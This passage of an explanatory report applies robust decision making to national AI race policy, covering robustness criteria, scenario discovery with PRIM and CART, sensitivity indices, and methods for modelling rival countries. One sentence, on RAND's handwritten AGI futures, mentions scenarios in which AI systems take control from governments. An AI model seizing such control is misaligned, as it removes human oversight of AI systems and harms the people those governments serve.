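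The mean and minimax regret agreed on 89 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the study and the measure. Maximin and the mean agreed on at least 90 per cent everywhere except Adelaide, where they agreed on 41 per cent. Many of the Adelaide plans did not meet demand in any year of the worst future, so maximin ranked them as equal.

These figures probably overstate how well the criteria would agree on AI policy. McPhail and colleagues found that agreement depends partly on how consistently one plan beats another across futures. If one plan is better in every future, the choice of criterion makes little difference, but in race models a policy that does best in one game can do worst in another.

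*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015), another water study, found a stronger effect. In the Research Triangle region of North Carolina, different definitions of robustness led to substantially different water supply plans. Two of its researchers give more detail in the slides *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (Reed and Herman, 2016). The water utilities wanted reliability above 99 per cent, restrictions on use in fewer than 20 per cent of years, and worst-case costs below 5 per cent. Of the measures compared, only a satisficing measure that combined several requirements led to a plan that met all three. A measure built from the users' own requirements has an advantage in meeting them, but the result still suggests that analysts should ask officials what they need before choosing a formula.

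*How robust is a robust policy?* compares five criteria on a policy for Europe's energy transition and recommends using several. It found that reporting a policy's average result separately from the spread around it was especially useful. For an AI strategy, the report to a minister could show the full table of scores first and then the winner under each criterion. The minister would then see that choosing acceleration by maximin means accepting a score of 35 in a future where unilateral restraint scores 95.

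### Searching for policies instead of listing them

The three policies in the table are fixed, but most real policies have settings. Conditional restraint, for example, has to specify how much evidence of racing would end the restraint, how fast the country would then accelerate, and how much it would spend on inspection. A search algorithm can try thousands of combinations of these settings. The usual type starts with random policies, keeps the better ones, mixes and slightly alters their settings, and repeats.

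When policies are scored on several measures, the search keeps those that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and strictly better on at least one. In Gan's example of an AI takeoff, racing is faster and a common rule is safer, so neither dominates the other if speed counts as a benefit. But the common rule, at 69 months and about a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe, would dominate a policy that took 80 months and carried a 10 per cent chance, so the search would discard the slower policy. The remaining policies form a trade-off curve, from which officials can see how much safety each extra month adds without having to weight the measures first.

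Bartholomew and Kwakkel, in *On considering robustness in the search phase of robust decision making* (2020), compare three ways of combining this search with robustness. Many-objective robust decision making searches in one reference future and then tests the results in many others. The multi-scenario version repeats the search in several futures before the test. Many-objective robust optimisation scores every candidate over a whole set of futures during the search. They tried all three on the lake problem, a standard test case, and found that policies were more robust the more the search took robustness into account.

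Achieving that robustness takes computing time. Trying 10,000 candidates in one future takes 10,000 runs, and testing the best 50 in 1,000 futures takes another 50,000. Scoring all 10,000 candidates in all 1,000 futures takes 10 million. That many runs is feasible for short race models. *Solving the robustness puzzle* (Sangiorgio and Castelletti, 2025) reports from two real water systems that the choice of method can have a significant effect when the futures cover a wide range, though the effect also depends on the criterion.

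Reed and Herman warn that lists of policies drawn up in advance can favour the status quo, and their slides show that searching by algorithm found more robust plans. Searching is also risky for race models, because an algorithm will exploit any mistake in the model. In the game by Abraham and colleagues, a second country's acceleration adds no danger, so a search would choose full speed whenever the rival is racing. Analysts should check whether a winning policy depends on an assumption like this before presenting it.

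### Is "good enough" a rational standard?

RDM researchers often describe their method as a way to frame decisions while leaving the choice to the decision-maker. They also recommend policies that perform acceptably in many futures, an approach philosophers call robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose this as the standard of rational choice when maximising expected utility may be self-deceptive. They argue that a person should decide what outcome is good enough and choose the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances.

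*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines whether that standard is justified. The basic argument for it is that a policy can be best under someone's best-guess probabilities but disastrous under others that the evidence does not rule out.

They contrast this with the view of the philosopher John Broome, who accepts that the evidence on climate change does not settle the probabilities but still recommends maximising expected value. His advice is to "do your best with probabilities and values". Suppose an official believes that only the first two futures in the invented table are possible. Unilateral restraint has the highest expected score if she thinks a prisoner's dilemma is less than 56 per cent likely, conditional restraint between 56 and 70 per cent, and acceleration above 70 per cent. Broome would have her choose a probability and act on it. A defender of robustness would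 reply that if the evidence is consistent with any probability from 40 to 80 per cent, her choice is arbitrary, and so is the resulting policy.

RDM can accommodate part of Broome's view by showing which policy each set of probabilities favours. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study in which Robalino and Lempert tested carbon taxes and technology subsidies over 1,611 combinations of parameter values. Combining the two policies was preferable when severe climate damage and departures from standard economic assumptions were both at least moderately likely.

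A more serious objection is that robust satisficing relies on hidden probabilities. If every future has the same probability, and each outcome counts as 1 if it is good enough and 0 if it isn't, a policy's expected value equals its satisficing share. An analyst who refuses to assign probabilities but recommends conditional restraint because it succeeds in 75 per cent of futures has in effect treated the four futures as equally likely.

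Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer to the objection for analysts who count probability distributions instead of futures. If no single distribution is the correct one, the share of distributions on which a policy does well is not the probability of anything. Analysts who count futures, as is usual in RDM, can't use this answer, because exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to evade in that case, and it applies in full to the race table.

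They also argue for counting the cases in which a policy is good enough rather than those in which it is best. Their argument treats each probability distribution as a voter, but it also works if each future is a voter. In the race table, acceleration and unilateral restraint are each best in two of the four futures. If the analyst lists two slightly different versions of acceleration, each best in one future, unilateral restraint wins with two futures against one for each version. This is the same vote-splitting that lets a less popular candidate beat two similar ones. Counting the futures in which each policy reaches a fixed minimum avoids the problem, because adding a new version does not change any other policy's count.

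This defence works only if the minimum is a fixed score. RDM studies often define "good enough" as low regret, and regret depends on which policies are on the list. Dropping acceleration changes the winner under minimax regret, even though acceleration comes last, because unilateral restraint's highest regret falls from 40 to 20 while conditional restraint's stays at 26. Lempert, Popper and Bankes chose regret because decision-makers don't want their choice to look foolish compared with the alternatives they had. Mogensen and Thorstad think a stable ranking matters much more.

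They reach no firm conclusion. Other voting methods might work better and need no minimum, and nobody can yet check whether robust satisficing leads to good results in the long run.

Someone who believes in expected utility can still use robust satisficing as an approximation. Both methods rank policies in the same order if all failures are about equally bad, all successes are about equally good, and both methods give each future the same weight. Treating all failures as about equally bad is often reasonable for a water agency, but not when one possible failure is human extinction.

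### What extinction does to each criterion

Suppose extinction scores −10,000 on the invented scale. The next table shows two changes, each made separately. In the first, accelerating in the coordination game causes extinction, so its score there drops from 35 to −10,000. In the second, the analyst keeps the original scores but adds a fifth future in which all three policies end in extinction.

| Criterion | Acceleration causes extinction in one future | Every policy ends in extinction in a fifth future |
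|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Conditional restraint wins instead of acceleration | Three-way tie |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | Unilateral restraint still wins; acceleration drops to −4,965 | Only the best scores separate the policies |
| Minimax regret | Conditional restraint still wins; acceleration's regret is 10,095 | No change, since nobody could have done better |
| Equal-weight mean | Unilateral restraint still wins; acceleration drops to about −2,458 | All means collapse, but the order is the same |
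| Satisficing share, minimum 45 | No change, since 35 was already a failure | All shares fall, but the order is the same |
| Info-gap horizon, minimum 45 | No change, for the same reason | No change if the new future is the most distant |

The satisficing share and the info-gap horizon count extinction like any other failure, so acceleration looks exactly as good as before. The mean, by contrast, is too sensitive to extinction. In an ensemble of 10,000 futures, a single score of −1,000,000 lowers a policy's mean by 100 points, the full range of the original scale. Someone who believes in expected utility would accept a drop that large if the chance of extinction were 1 in 10,000, but that figure comes from the number of futures the analyst ran and is not evidence of how likely extinction is.

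Regret fails in another way. In the fifth future, every policy has a regret of zero, so minimax regret ignores an outcome that kills everyone. Mogensen and Thorstad similarly argue that a runaway greenhouse effect would still be a catastrophe if people discovered that they could no longer prevent it. They therefore favour a standard for global catastrophes that does not depend on which actions are available.

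In a race model, analysts can apply such a standard by reporting the chance of extinction as a separate measure with its own limit. For example, a government might require the chance to stay below 1 per cent in nearly all futures, and compare policies on the other measures only if they meet that requirement. Analysts should also report the size of the chance, because under the limit alone a 2 per cent chance and a 60 per cent chance would count as the same failure. If no policy meets the limit, analysts can compare policies only by the size of that chance.

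## Finding the conditions in which a policy fails

Officials who learn that a policy fails in 40 per cent of futures can't repair it until they know what those futures have in common. They can find out through scenario discovery, the step that identified the three dangerous conditions in the Southern California water study. Analysts mark every run as a failure or a success, search with an algorithm for a few conditions that isolate the failures, check that the conditions aren't an accident of the sample, and put them into words.

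### Voluntary restraint in the two-country game

Suppose two countries promise to hold back but agree on no inspections or penalties. In the game by Abraham and colleagues, this promise cannot hold when (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c, because the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Here x is the chance that a careful country still beats a hasty one, A − B is the gap between first and second prize, and c is the harm from haste. The analyst therefore marks every case that meets this condition as a failure of voluntary restraint.

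Suppose also that experts can give only wide ranges: 0 to 0.5 for x, 0 to 1 for A − B, and 0 to 0.25 for c. If the analyst samples each range evenly, about 45 per cent of the futures are dilemmas, though a different range for c would change that share. The next table splits the ranges of x and A − B at their midpoints and shows the share of dilemmas in each quarter of the futures.

| | A − B below 0.5 | A − B above 0.5 |
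|---|---|---|
| x below 0.25 | 37% | 93% |
| x above 0.25 | 13% | 37% |

The quarter with 93 per cent is an example of a box, a region that an analyst describes by setting limits on some of the parameters. Two ratios measure its quality:

density = failures in the box ÷ futures in the box

coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures

Out of 10,000 futures, about 2,500 would fall in this box, and about 2,330 of those would be dilemmas, so the box's density is 93 per cent. The whole sample would contain about 4,520 dilemmas, so the box's coverage is 52 per cent.

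Voluntary restraint almost always fails if a hasty country would beat a careful one more than three times in four and the gap between first and second prize is in the upper half of its range. Officials who think both conditions hold should not rely on a promise alone. But those who reject one of the conditions can't assume that a promise is safe, because 29 per cent of the futures that don't meet both conditions are also dilemmas. The rest are coordination games, in which both countries may still race.

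### Peeling and pasting

Analysts usually search for boxes with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher (1999) introduced in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data*. PRIM starts with a box that contains every future. It then compares the thin slices at both ends of each parameter's range and peels off the one whose removal raises the density most.

With slices of 10 per cent, the slice with the highest x and the slice with the smallest prize gap tie for removal at the first step in the two-country game. Only 5 per cent of the futures in each are dilemmas, compared with 17 per cent in the slice with the highest c and between 74 and 89 per cent in the slices at the opposite ends of the three ranges. Removing either of the tied slices raises the density of dilemmas from 45 to 50 per cent and loses only 1 per cent of the dilemmas.

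PRIM repeats this step until the box holds too few runs to judge. An early cut may have removed too much, so PRIM can then paste thin slices back on, as long as the density does not fall. Cutting in thin slices makes the search more careful, but *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) warns that it sometimes trims the ends of a range that should have stayed whole.

Each peel leaves a smaller box, usually with higher density and lower coverage, so the successive boxes form a curve of density against coverage. The next table gives some boxes for the two-country game, calculated directly from its formula.

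| Conditions | Share of futures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45% | 100% |
| x below 0.25 | 50% | 65% | 72% |
| x below 0.3, A − B above 0.4 | 36% | 85% | 67% |
| x below 0.25, A − B above 0.5 | 25% | 93% | 52% |
| x below 0.3, A − B above 0.4, c below 0.2 | 29% | 92% | 59% |
| x below 0.25, A − B above 0.5, c below 0.125 | 12.5% | 100% | 28% |

The algorithm gives users many boxes to choose from, each with a different mix of coverage, density and ease of interpretation (Lempert, 2020). An official who wants to know when voluntary restraint is very likely to fail needs high density, while one who wants warning of most failures needs high coverage. Adding a limit on c can raise coverage from 52 to 59 per cent at nearly the same density, but the official then has to explain three conditions instead of two.

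ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, cite advice to use no more than three or four regions, each based on two or three uncertainties.

### Decision trees

The main alternative to PRIM is a decision tree, usually built with an algorithm called CART (Classification and Regression Trees). CART chooses the parameter and value that best separate failures from successes, splits the futures in two there, then splits each group again in the same way. Unlike PRIM, it assigns every future to a region. A tree that split x and A − B at their midpoints would produce the four quarters in the first table.

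A CART tree uses up its data quickly. If every split halves the group, six splits reduce 1,000 runs to about 16, whereas PRIM takes 39 peels to do the same if each peel removes 10 per cent of the remaining runs. Friedman and Fisher call PRIM, their method, patient for this reason. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* reports that CART often achieves better coverage and density, but that analysts generally find PRIM more useful for policy because CART can need too many regions.

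Both algorithms can only approximate slanted or curved boundaries in steps. The boundary in the two-country game is curved, so no box can match it exactly. An analyst who knows the formula can add a column for (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. The single condition that this ratio exceeds 1 then has perfect density and coverage, and it is easy to explain as the gain from haste being greater than the harm.

In a larger model, analysts may not know which combination of parameters to try, so some algorithms look for slanted boundaries themselves. Ter Horst and colleagues tested one, HHCART(D), on artificial shapes and found that it did no better than PRIM and CART. Slanted rules are also hard to discuss, because each one uses a weighted sum of several parameters, such as economic growth, fuel prices and investment risk.

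### Checking a box: the renewable energy study

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010), Ben Bryant and Robert Lempert set out a way to test boxes and applied it to a proposal for the United States to get 25 per cent of its energy from renewable sources by 2025. They varied nine uncertain parameters, and in 89 of 882 runs the policy was costly enough to count as a case of interest.

*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench software, repeats the analysis on their data and gets slightly different numbers. PRIM's final box had a density of 100 per cent, but it used six conditions and covered only half of the costly runs. An earlier box on the curve used four conditions and had 77 per cent density and 75 per cent coverage. The next table shows how its conditions did on two checks.

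| Condition | Resamples in which it reappeared | Probability of a result this good by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Biomass supply below 756, in a range of 450 to 998 | 10 of 10 | 0.000005 |
| Demand elasticity above −0.42, so people cut their use little when prices rise | 10 of 10 | Below 0.000001 |
| Price of fallback biomass supplies above 150, in a range of 90 to 200 | 10 of 10 | Below 0.000001 |
| Cost of cellulosic fuel, made from woody plants and crop waste, above 73 | 9 of 10 | 0.16 |

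In the resampling test, analysts repeat the search on random samples of the runs and count how often each condition returns. The quasi-p-value test estimates the chance that a condition improved the box by luck. Without the limit on fuel cost, the box held 95 runs, of which 68, or 72 per cent, were costly. With it, the box held 87 runs, of which 67 were costly. If each of 87 runs had a 72 per cent chance of being costly, 67 or more would be costly about 16 per cent of the time, so the extra condition may have added nothing.

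Fuel cost reappeared in nine resamples but failed the test for luck, and the tutorial drops it. Density then falls to 72 per cent, coverage rises slightly to 76 per cent, and the result is a simpler scenario in which biomass is scarce, the fallback is expensive, and people keep using energy as prices rise.

CART divided the same runs into eight regions. The best two together contained 83 per cent of the costly runs, and 57 per cent of the runs in them were costly. CART did not use biomass supply to define any region, although PRIM's condition on it had passed both checks. The fact that one algorithm leaves out a parameter is therefore weak evidence that the parameter doesn't matter.

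### How the search can mislead

PRIM finds one box at a time, so analysts remove the runs in the first box and search again. In the renewable energy data, only 21 costly runs remained for the second search. Its best candidate scored 0.35, below the required minimum of 0.8, so those runs stayed unexplained. Analysts should report unexplained runs, because a policy that addresses the named scenario may not address them.

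The search is also less reliable when large groups of failures lie far apart. *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014) cites earlier work showing that PRIM can fail when there are two or more peaks and many parameters. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, explain that PRIM always takes the step that looks best at the time, so it can get stuck at a box that is better than nearby boxes but not the best overall.

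Race models are likely to produce separate groups of failures. For example, conditional restraint could fail because the gain from haste is large, or because a rival can hide its progress, even if the gain is small. A single box of parameter ranges that covered both groups would also contain many successes. Analysts can avoid this by sorting failures by cause and searching for each cause separately. They should also search each race model separately, since the uncertain parameters in one model may have no counterpart in another.

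Treating related inputs as independent causes a different problem. The two-country sample does this with x and c, so it includes futures in which haste adds a lot of speed and does almost no harm. Suppose the harm always rises in proportion to the speed gained, with c = 0.5 × (0.5 − x). All three ranges stay the same, but the game is now a dilemma whenever A − B exceeds 0.5, regardless of x. If experts believe that two parameters vary together, the analyst should sample them jointly and see whether the box changes.

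Analysts can also get a more convenient result by moving the line between failure and success. A supporter of voluntary restraint might argue that no country would break a promise for a trivial gain, and so count a failure only if the gain from racing alone exceeds 0.05. The share of failures would then drop from 45 to 31 per cent. That definition is defensible, but officials should set the line in advance, just as they should with a satisficing minimum.

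When officials disagree about goals, no single threshold for failure will satisfy them all. *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change* (Gerst, Wang and Borsuk, 2013) describes a method that searches across several measures at once, so users need not agree on one threshold or one set of weights. A simpler option is to run a separate search for each measure.

Finally, a box may vanish when the analyst draws a new sample. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, attribute this to the small number of runs used to choose each cut. If each cut removes a slice containing a share α of the remaining runs, a slice holds about α(1 − α)ʲN of the original N runs after j cuts. With 200 runs and 5 per cent slices, a slice holds only about six runs after ten cuts. If the policy really fails in half of the futures in a slice, an estimate from six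 runs has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so PRIM can easily remove the wrong slice.

One way to reduce the number of simulation runs needed is to train a statistical model on the original runs, use it to label many new futures, and then run PRIM on those. In experiments, this reduced the number of runs needed by 75 per cent on average. Most race models can be run thousands more times instead, so analysts can test the box PRIM finds on a fresh sample.

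### Measuring how much each uncertainty matters

A box shows where failures are concentrated, but it can hide how important a parameter is. Global sensitivity analysis measures how much each parameter contributes to the variation in results across its whole range, usually with Sobol indices.

Let Y be 1 if a future is a failure and 0 if it is not. A parameter X has two indices:

first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

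total index = 1 − Var(E[Y | all parameters except X]) ÷ Var(Y)

The first-order index is the share of the variation in Y that X explains by itself. The total index also includes the share that X explains in combination with other parameters.

In the two-country game, the first-order indices are 0.22 for x, 0.22 for A − B and 0.21 for c. They sum to 0.65, so just over a third of the variation comes from combinations of the parameters. The total indices are 0.53, 0.53 and 0.51. The harm from haste (c) therefore matters almost as much as the other two parameters, although the two-condition box leaves it out. An official who saw only the box might mistakenly cut research on that harm.

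The indices have the opposite weakness. They show that x matters, but not whether high or low values of x are dangerous, or at what value the danger begins. Analysts with dozens of parameters can calculate the indices first, drop any parameter whose total index is close to zero, and then search for boxes using the rest. The standard formulas assume independent inputs, so the indices can also be misleading when inputs are related.

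### From a box to a scenario

In a meeting, an analyst might call the box from the worked example "Haste wins" and describe it as the conditions in which a country that neglects safety beats an equal but careful rival more than three times in four, and whoever comes second loses most of what there was to win. Officials can then ask engineers how much time safety work takes and economists how much a second mover would lose.

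Officials can also ask how likely the scenario would have to be before they changed course. Voluntary restraint fails in 93 per cent of futures inside the box and 29 per cent outside it. If an official gives the scenario a probability P and treats the futures within each region as equally likely, the chance of failure is 0.93P + 0.29(1 − P). This exceeds one half when P is above about a third, so the official needs to judge only whether the scenario's probability is above or below that threshold.

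The next step is to revise the policy. Suppose the agreement included a penalty of 0.05 for racing alone, a fifth of the highest value of c. The failure rate outside the box would fall from 29 to 14 per cent, but inside the box it would fall only from 93 to 83 per cent. Even a penalty of 0.25 would leave a failure rate of 19 per cent inside the box. A modest penalty is worth having if officials doubt that haste brings an advantage, but if they think it does, they need a much larger penalty or a different policy.

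Scenario planners have traditionally written their futures by hand. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), for example, Barry Pavel and colleagues at RAND describe eight AGI futures that differ in how centralised development is and who gains power. Handwritten futures can include events that no race model contains, such as AI systems taking control from governments. But Lempert and colleagues point out that choosing a few scenarios to represent many possible futures can look arbitrary or biased.

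A discovered scenario is easier to justify including, because it describes where a particular policy fails and anyone with the model and the data can repeat the search. Its uses are also narrower, since "Haste pays" is a warning about voluntary restraint and a different policy would need its own search.

Analysts can use the two kinds of scenario together by giving each hand-written future rough values for x, A − B and c. If none of the eight futures falls inside the box, the set does not test voluntary restraint where it is weakest, and the writers should add a future that does. If the main event in one of the futures has no matching parameter, the model leaves something out.

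## Rivals who respond to the policy

RDM developed in water and climate planning, where the main uncertainties do not react to the plan. In an AI race, the main uncertainty is often how a rival will act, and the rival can watch the policy and adapt to it.

The formula m = R(x, l) has no place for this reaction, so it becomes

m = R(x, l, a(x, l)),

where a(x, l) is the rival's decision rule, which gives its action in circumstances x when it faces policy l. A future should then contain the rival's rule instead of its action.

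If the rival's actions are fixed in the model, a regret calculation might compare acceleration with restraint against a rival that races in both cases, although the rival may be racing only because of the acceleration. Scenario discovery can lead to the same mistake if the rival's racing is treated as an external condition under which a policy fails, when the policy caused the racing.

### How a safety advance can leave both countries worse off

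In the two-country game by Abraham and colleagues, suppose again that the prizes are 10 and 2, that a careful country beats a hasty one 20 per cent of the time, and that the harm from haste, c, is 3. Now suppose researchers make rushed systems safer, which cuts c to 1.

If the rival's action is fixed, the advance never lowers the payoff. Mutual restraint still yields 6, and every other combination yields 2 more than before. But accelerating against a restrained rival now yields 7.4 instead of 5.4, which is more than the 6 from restraint, so mutual restraint is no longer stable.

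| Before the advance | Payoff before | Payoff after, if nobody changes course | Payoff after, if both choose again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Both race | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Once c is below 2.4, both countries race and each gets 6 − c. The most damaging advance is therefore one that brings c just below 2.4, which leaves each country with about 3.6. Only an advance that eliminated the harm would bring them back to 6.

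An advance can also weaken restraint before c falls to 2.4. A country that holds back gains c − 2.4 if its rival also holds back, and loses 2.4 if the rival races. It should therefore hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least 2.4/c. This threshold is 60 per cent at c = 4 and 80 per cent at c = 3, so an advance that lowers c from 4 to 3 leaves mutual restraint possible, but less doubt about the rival is enough to end it.

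Safety research has the opposite effect in the model by Fudenberg and Koh, where it raises the speed at which firms can develop AI safely. With the profit figures used earlier and a constant hazard, raising that speed from 0.5 to 0.75 halves the hazard needed for pacing, from 2 to 1 per cent a year. But when the hazard rises steadily with the leader's distance above the safety threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety work advances almost as fast as the firms can. Analysts testing a safety programme therefore need to specify whether it makes fast development less harmful or lets firms develop AI safely at a higher speed.

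### Sampling the rival's move, or assuming the worst

The simplest way to include a rival is to sample its action as one more uncertainty, which only doubles the number of runs if the rival has two possible actions. If the rival races in half of the futures, accelerating is worth 4.2 on average before the safety advance and 6.2 after it, while holding back is worth 3.3 before and 4.3 after. The advance looks beneficial under both policies because the method assumes that the rival ignores it. That assumption is reasonable if the rival cannot see the policy or has already committed to an action.

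Sampling the rival's rules is more realistic but takes more work. With two policies and two possible responses, there are four rules: always race, never race, race only after the advance, and race only if there is no advance. With seven policies and three responses, there are 3⁷, or 2,187, rules. Analysts have to pick a few plausible ones, and people playing the rival in a wargame may suggest others that the analysts missed.

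Another approach is to score each policy by the rival's most damaging response:

score of policy l in future f = lowest S(l, f, a) over all the rival's actions a.

Testing a policy against every rival action takes little computation if the rival has only a few. A rival that can combine seven on-or-off levers has 128 possible actions, so each policy needs 128 runs in every future unless a search algorithm can find the worst action sooner.

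The method assumes that the rival will do as much damage as it can, even if it harms itself. This suits a contest in which one side's loss is the other's gain, but it can mislead badly in a race where both sides fear a disaster. In the two-country game, racing is always the rival's most damaging response, and the best reply is always to race too, so a worst-case planner would race even if c were 100.

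### Solving for an equilibrium in every future

Analysts can instead let both sides choose, and record the equilibrium in each future. This assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs, calculates its best choice and correctly predicts what the other will do. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, which presents an alternative method, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) object that opponents in security problems conceal their payoffs. They also note that people often do not behave as game theory prescribes. Experiments on AI races can help to check this.

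A two-by-two game has four outcomes. If each side can use any combination of seven on/off levers, there are 16,384 outcomes in each future, and testing them all in 1,000 futures takes more than 16 million model runs.

Some futures also have no single outcome to score. At c = 3, both countries may hold back and get 6 each, or both may race and get 3 each. They may also aim at different equilibria. The country that holds back then gets 0.6 and the other gets 5.4.

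One solution is to add a selection rule to each future. An optimistic rule picks the equilibrium that both countries prefer, and a conservative one assumes that they keep doing what they do now. A third rule has each country choose the option that does better against a rival that is equally likely to race or hold back. Game theorists call the resulting equilibrium risk-dominant. Under this rule, both countries race unless c exceeds 4.8.

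The safety advance lowers each country's payoff from 6 to 5 if both would have shown restraint without it, and raises it from 3 to 5 otherwise. Its average effect is positive if the chance of mutual restraint without it is below two-thirds. Officials can judge whether that chance is above or below two-thirds without agreeing on an exact probability.

Analysts can report a satisficing share as a range. If a policy reaches the minimum in every equilibrium in 400 of 1,000 futures, and only in the better equilibrium in another 350, it succeeds in 40 to 75 per cent of futures. A separate scenario search on the 350 would show where success depends on each side's confidence in the other. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that a treaty in such a game does not strictly need enforcement, and that the hard part is verification and assurance.

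### Robust games and the rival's own uncertainty

The rival doesn't know how harmful a rushed AI programme would be either. In 2006, Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas proposed a type of game for players who know only that the payoffs lie somewhere in a given set U. *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) calls these games distribution-free, because the players need no probabilities. Each player chooses the strategy s with the best guaranteed payoff, given the other's strategy t:

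choose s to maximise the lowest u(s, t) over all payoff functions u in U.

A robust equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each player's strategy maximizes its worst-case payoff, given the other's strategy. The worst case concerns only uncertainty about the payoffs, since each player still expects the other to follow its equilibrium strategy.

Suppose both countries know only that c lies between 1 and 5. The worst case is always c = 5, where accelerating alone is worth 3.4 and mutual restraint 6. Mutual restraint is therefore stable even if the true c is 1, where ordinary equilibrium analysis would predict a race. Mutual racing is also stable.

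This example takes no more computation to solve than one ordinary game with c = 5. In larger games, the worst payoffs may differ for each strategy, so each player's choice of strategy includes a second optimisation to find them. *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control* extends the approach to games with many periods and gives a mathematical programme for finding an equilibrium.

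Robust games are misleading if the rival is not cautious in the way the model assumes. If Beijing believed that c was close to 1, it would race no matter how cautious Washington was. The assumption can matter in practice. *Robust games* (Radi, 2017) applies the model to two firms choosing how much to produce and finds significant differences from the ordinary version.

Uncertainty about the harm from haste can support restraint, but not knowing what the other country will do weakens the case for it. If Beijing prepares for the worst that Washington might do, it races at every value of c. If it minimises its maximum regret, it races unless c exceeds 4.8. Publishing evidence that haste is dangerous may therefore achieve little unless Beijing also has reason to expect American restraint.

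### Adversarial risk analysis

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) combines risk analysis with game theory to advise one side. The analyst works through the rival's decision to build a probability distribution over the rival's actions, rather than solving the game for everyone.

She begins with distributions for what the rival wants and believes. She draws one set of values, finds the rival's best response to policy l, and repeats this many times. The probability of each response a is

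π(a | l) = draws in which a is the rival's best response ÷ all draws.

She then chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff, Σ π(a | l) × payoff(l, a).

Suppose an American analyst puts c at 3 and thinks Beijing's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 5. If Washington moves first and Beijing can verify what it does, Beijing will match American restraint whenever its estimate is above 2.4, which has a 65 per cent chance. Restraint is worth 0.65 × 6 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 4.1, while acceleration is worth only 3 because Beijing would race in reply.

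If neither side can see the other's choice, the analyst must also guess how much Beijing trusts Washington. If she treats every level of trust from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, Beijing holds back in only 21 per cent of draws. Restraint is then worth 1.7 and acceleration 3.5, so the recommendation changes from restraint to acceleration.

With 128 policies, 1,000 futures and 1,000 draws in each, a computer has to solve the rival's problem 128 million times. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) adds that real decisions usually have several parts, and outcomes more complicated than success or failure. But the method needs fewer judgements than a full Bayesian game, which gives every player a probability distribution over every other player's type. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), when n players choose at the same time, the method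 needs n − 1 distributions instead of n(n − 1), or 4 instead of 20 for five players.

Banks and colleagues report that the method's solutions tend to be more robust than Nash equilibria, which rely on point estimates of the opponent's judgements. They helped develop the method, so independent tests would be more persuasive. They also show that when the opponent sees the policy before acting, the method gives the same answer as a Bayesian game. In that case, its advantage is that it provides a procedure for constructing the probabilities.

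People who face deep uncertainty may reject those probabilities. If Beijing's estimate of c lies between 1 and 3, it reciprocates in only 30 per cent of draws, and visible restraint is worth 2.2, less than acceleration. Analysts can repeat the calculation with different distributions and report where the recommended policy changes. Here, visible restraint is better if the chance that Beijing reciprocates is above 44 per cent.

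### Limited reasoning and learning

The analyst may not know how the rival reasons, either. Banks and colleagues call this "concept uncertainty". They suggest assigning a probability to each way of reasoning, for example one-third each to a rival who seeks an equilibrium, one who does not think strategically, and one who thinks one step ahead.

Level-k reasoning, which Stahl and Wilson developed in the 1990s, describes how many steps ahead a player thinks. A level-0 player does not think strategically. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on. Studies suggest that people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess.

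Each level adds only one best-response calculation per future, but the analyst has to describe another layer of beliefs, such as what Beijing thinks Washington thinks about Beijing. The description of level 0 can also determine the result. At c = 3, every higher level holds back if a level-0 country holds back, but races if a level-0 country chooses at random with even odds.

Learning models replace this reasoning with experience. In fictitious play, a country estimates the chance of restraint from a simple count:

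chance of restraint = (initial count + rounds of restraint observed) ÷ (all initial counts + all rounds observed).

Suppose both countries start with counts of 9 for restraint and 1 for racing. Each sees a 90 per cent chance that the other will show restraint, above the 80 per cent needed at c = 3, so both hold back. A safety advance then cuts c to 1 for two rounds, and both race. When a new danger returns c to 3, their estimate is 9/12, or 75 per cent, so they keep racing from then on, even though the advance was temporary.

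Simulating 100 rounds of fictitious play means solving 100 small games in each future, and more if chance plays a part. The method can mislead because it counts how often a rival raced but ignores why, whereas real planners might recognise that the danger had been lower for two rounds. A rival could also manipulate the count by holding back in public and racing in secret. Under suitable conditions, fictitious play approaches an equilibrium as the number of rounds grows without limit, but an AI race may last only a few.

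The table gives the value of the safety advance under each method. In the robust game and adversarial risk analysis, the advance cuts the whole range of 1 to 5 by two-thirds.

| Method | Payoff at c = 3 | Payoff at c = 1 | Effect of the advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's action sampled at even odds | 4.2 | 6.2 | +2 |
| Worst-case response | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Equilibrium in every future | 6 or 3 | 5 | −1 or +2 |
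| Robust game | 6 or 3 | 5 | −1 or +2 |
| Adversarial risk analysis, visible policy | 4.1 | 5 | +0.9 |
| Level-k, starting from restraint | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Level-k, starting from even odds | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Learning, starting at 90% trust | 6 | 5 | −1 |

In every method that yields a loss, the countries hold back before the advance. Before approving the safety programme, officials should therefore ask how likely the countries would be to hold back without it.

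### Terrorism insurance: who responds to what

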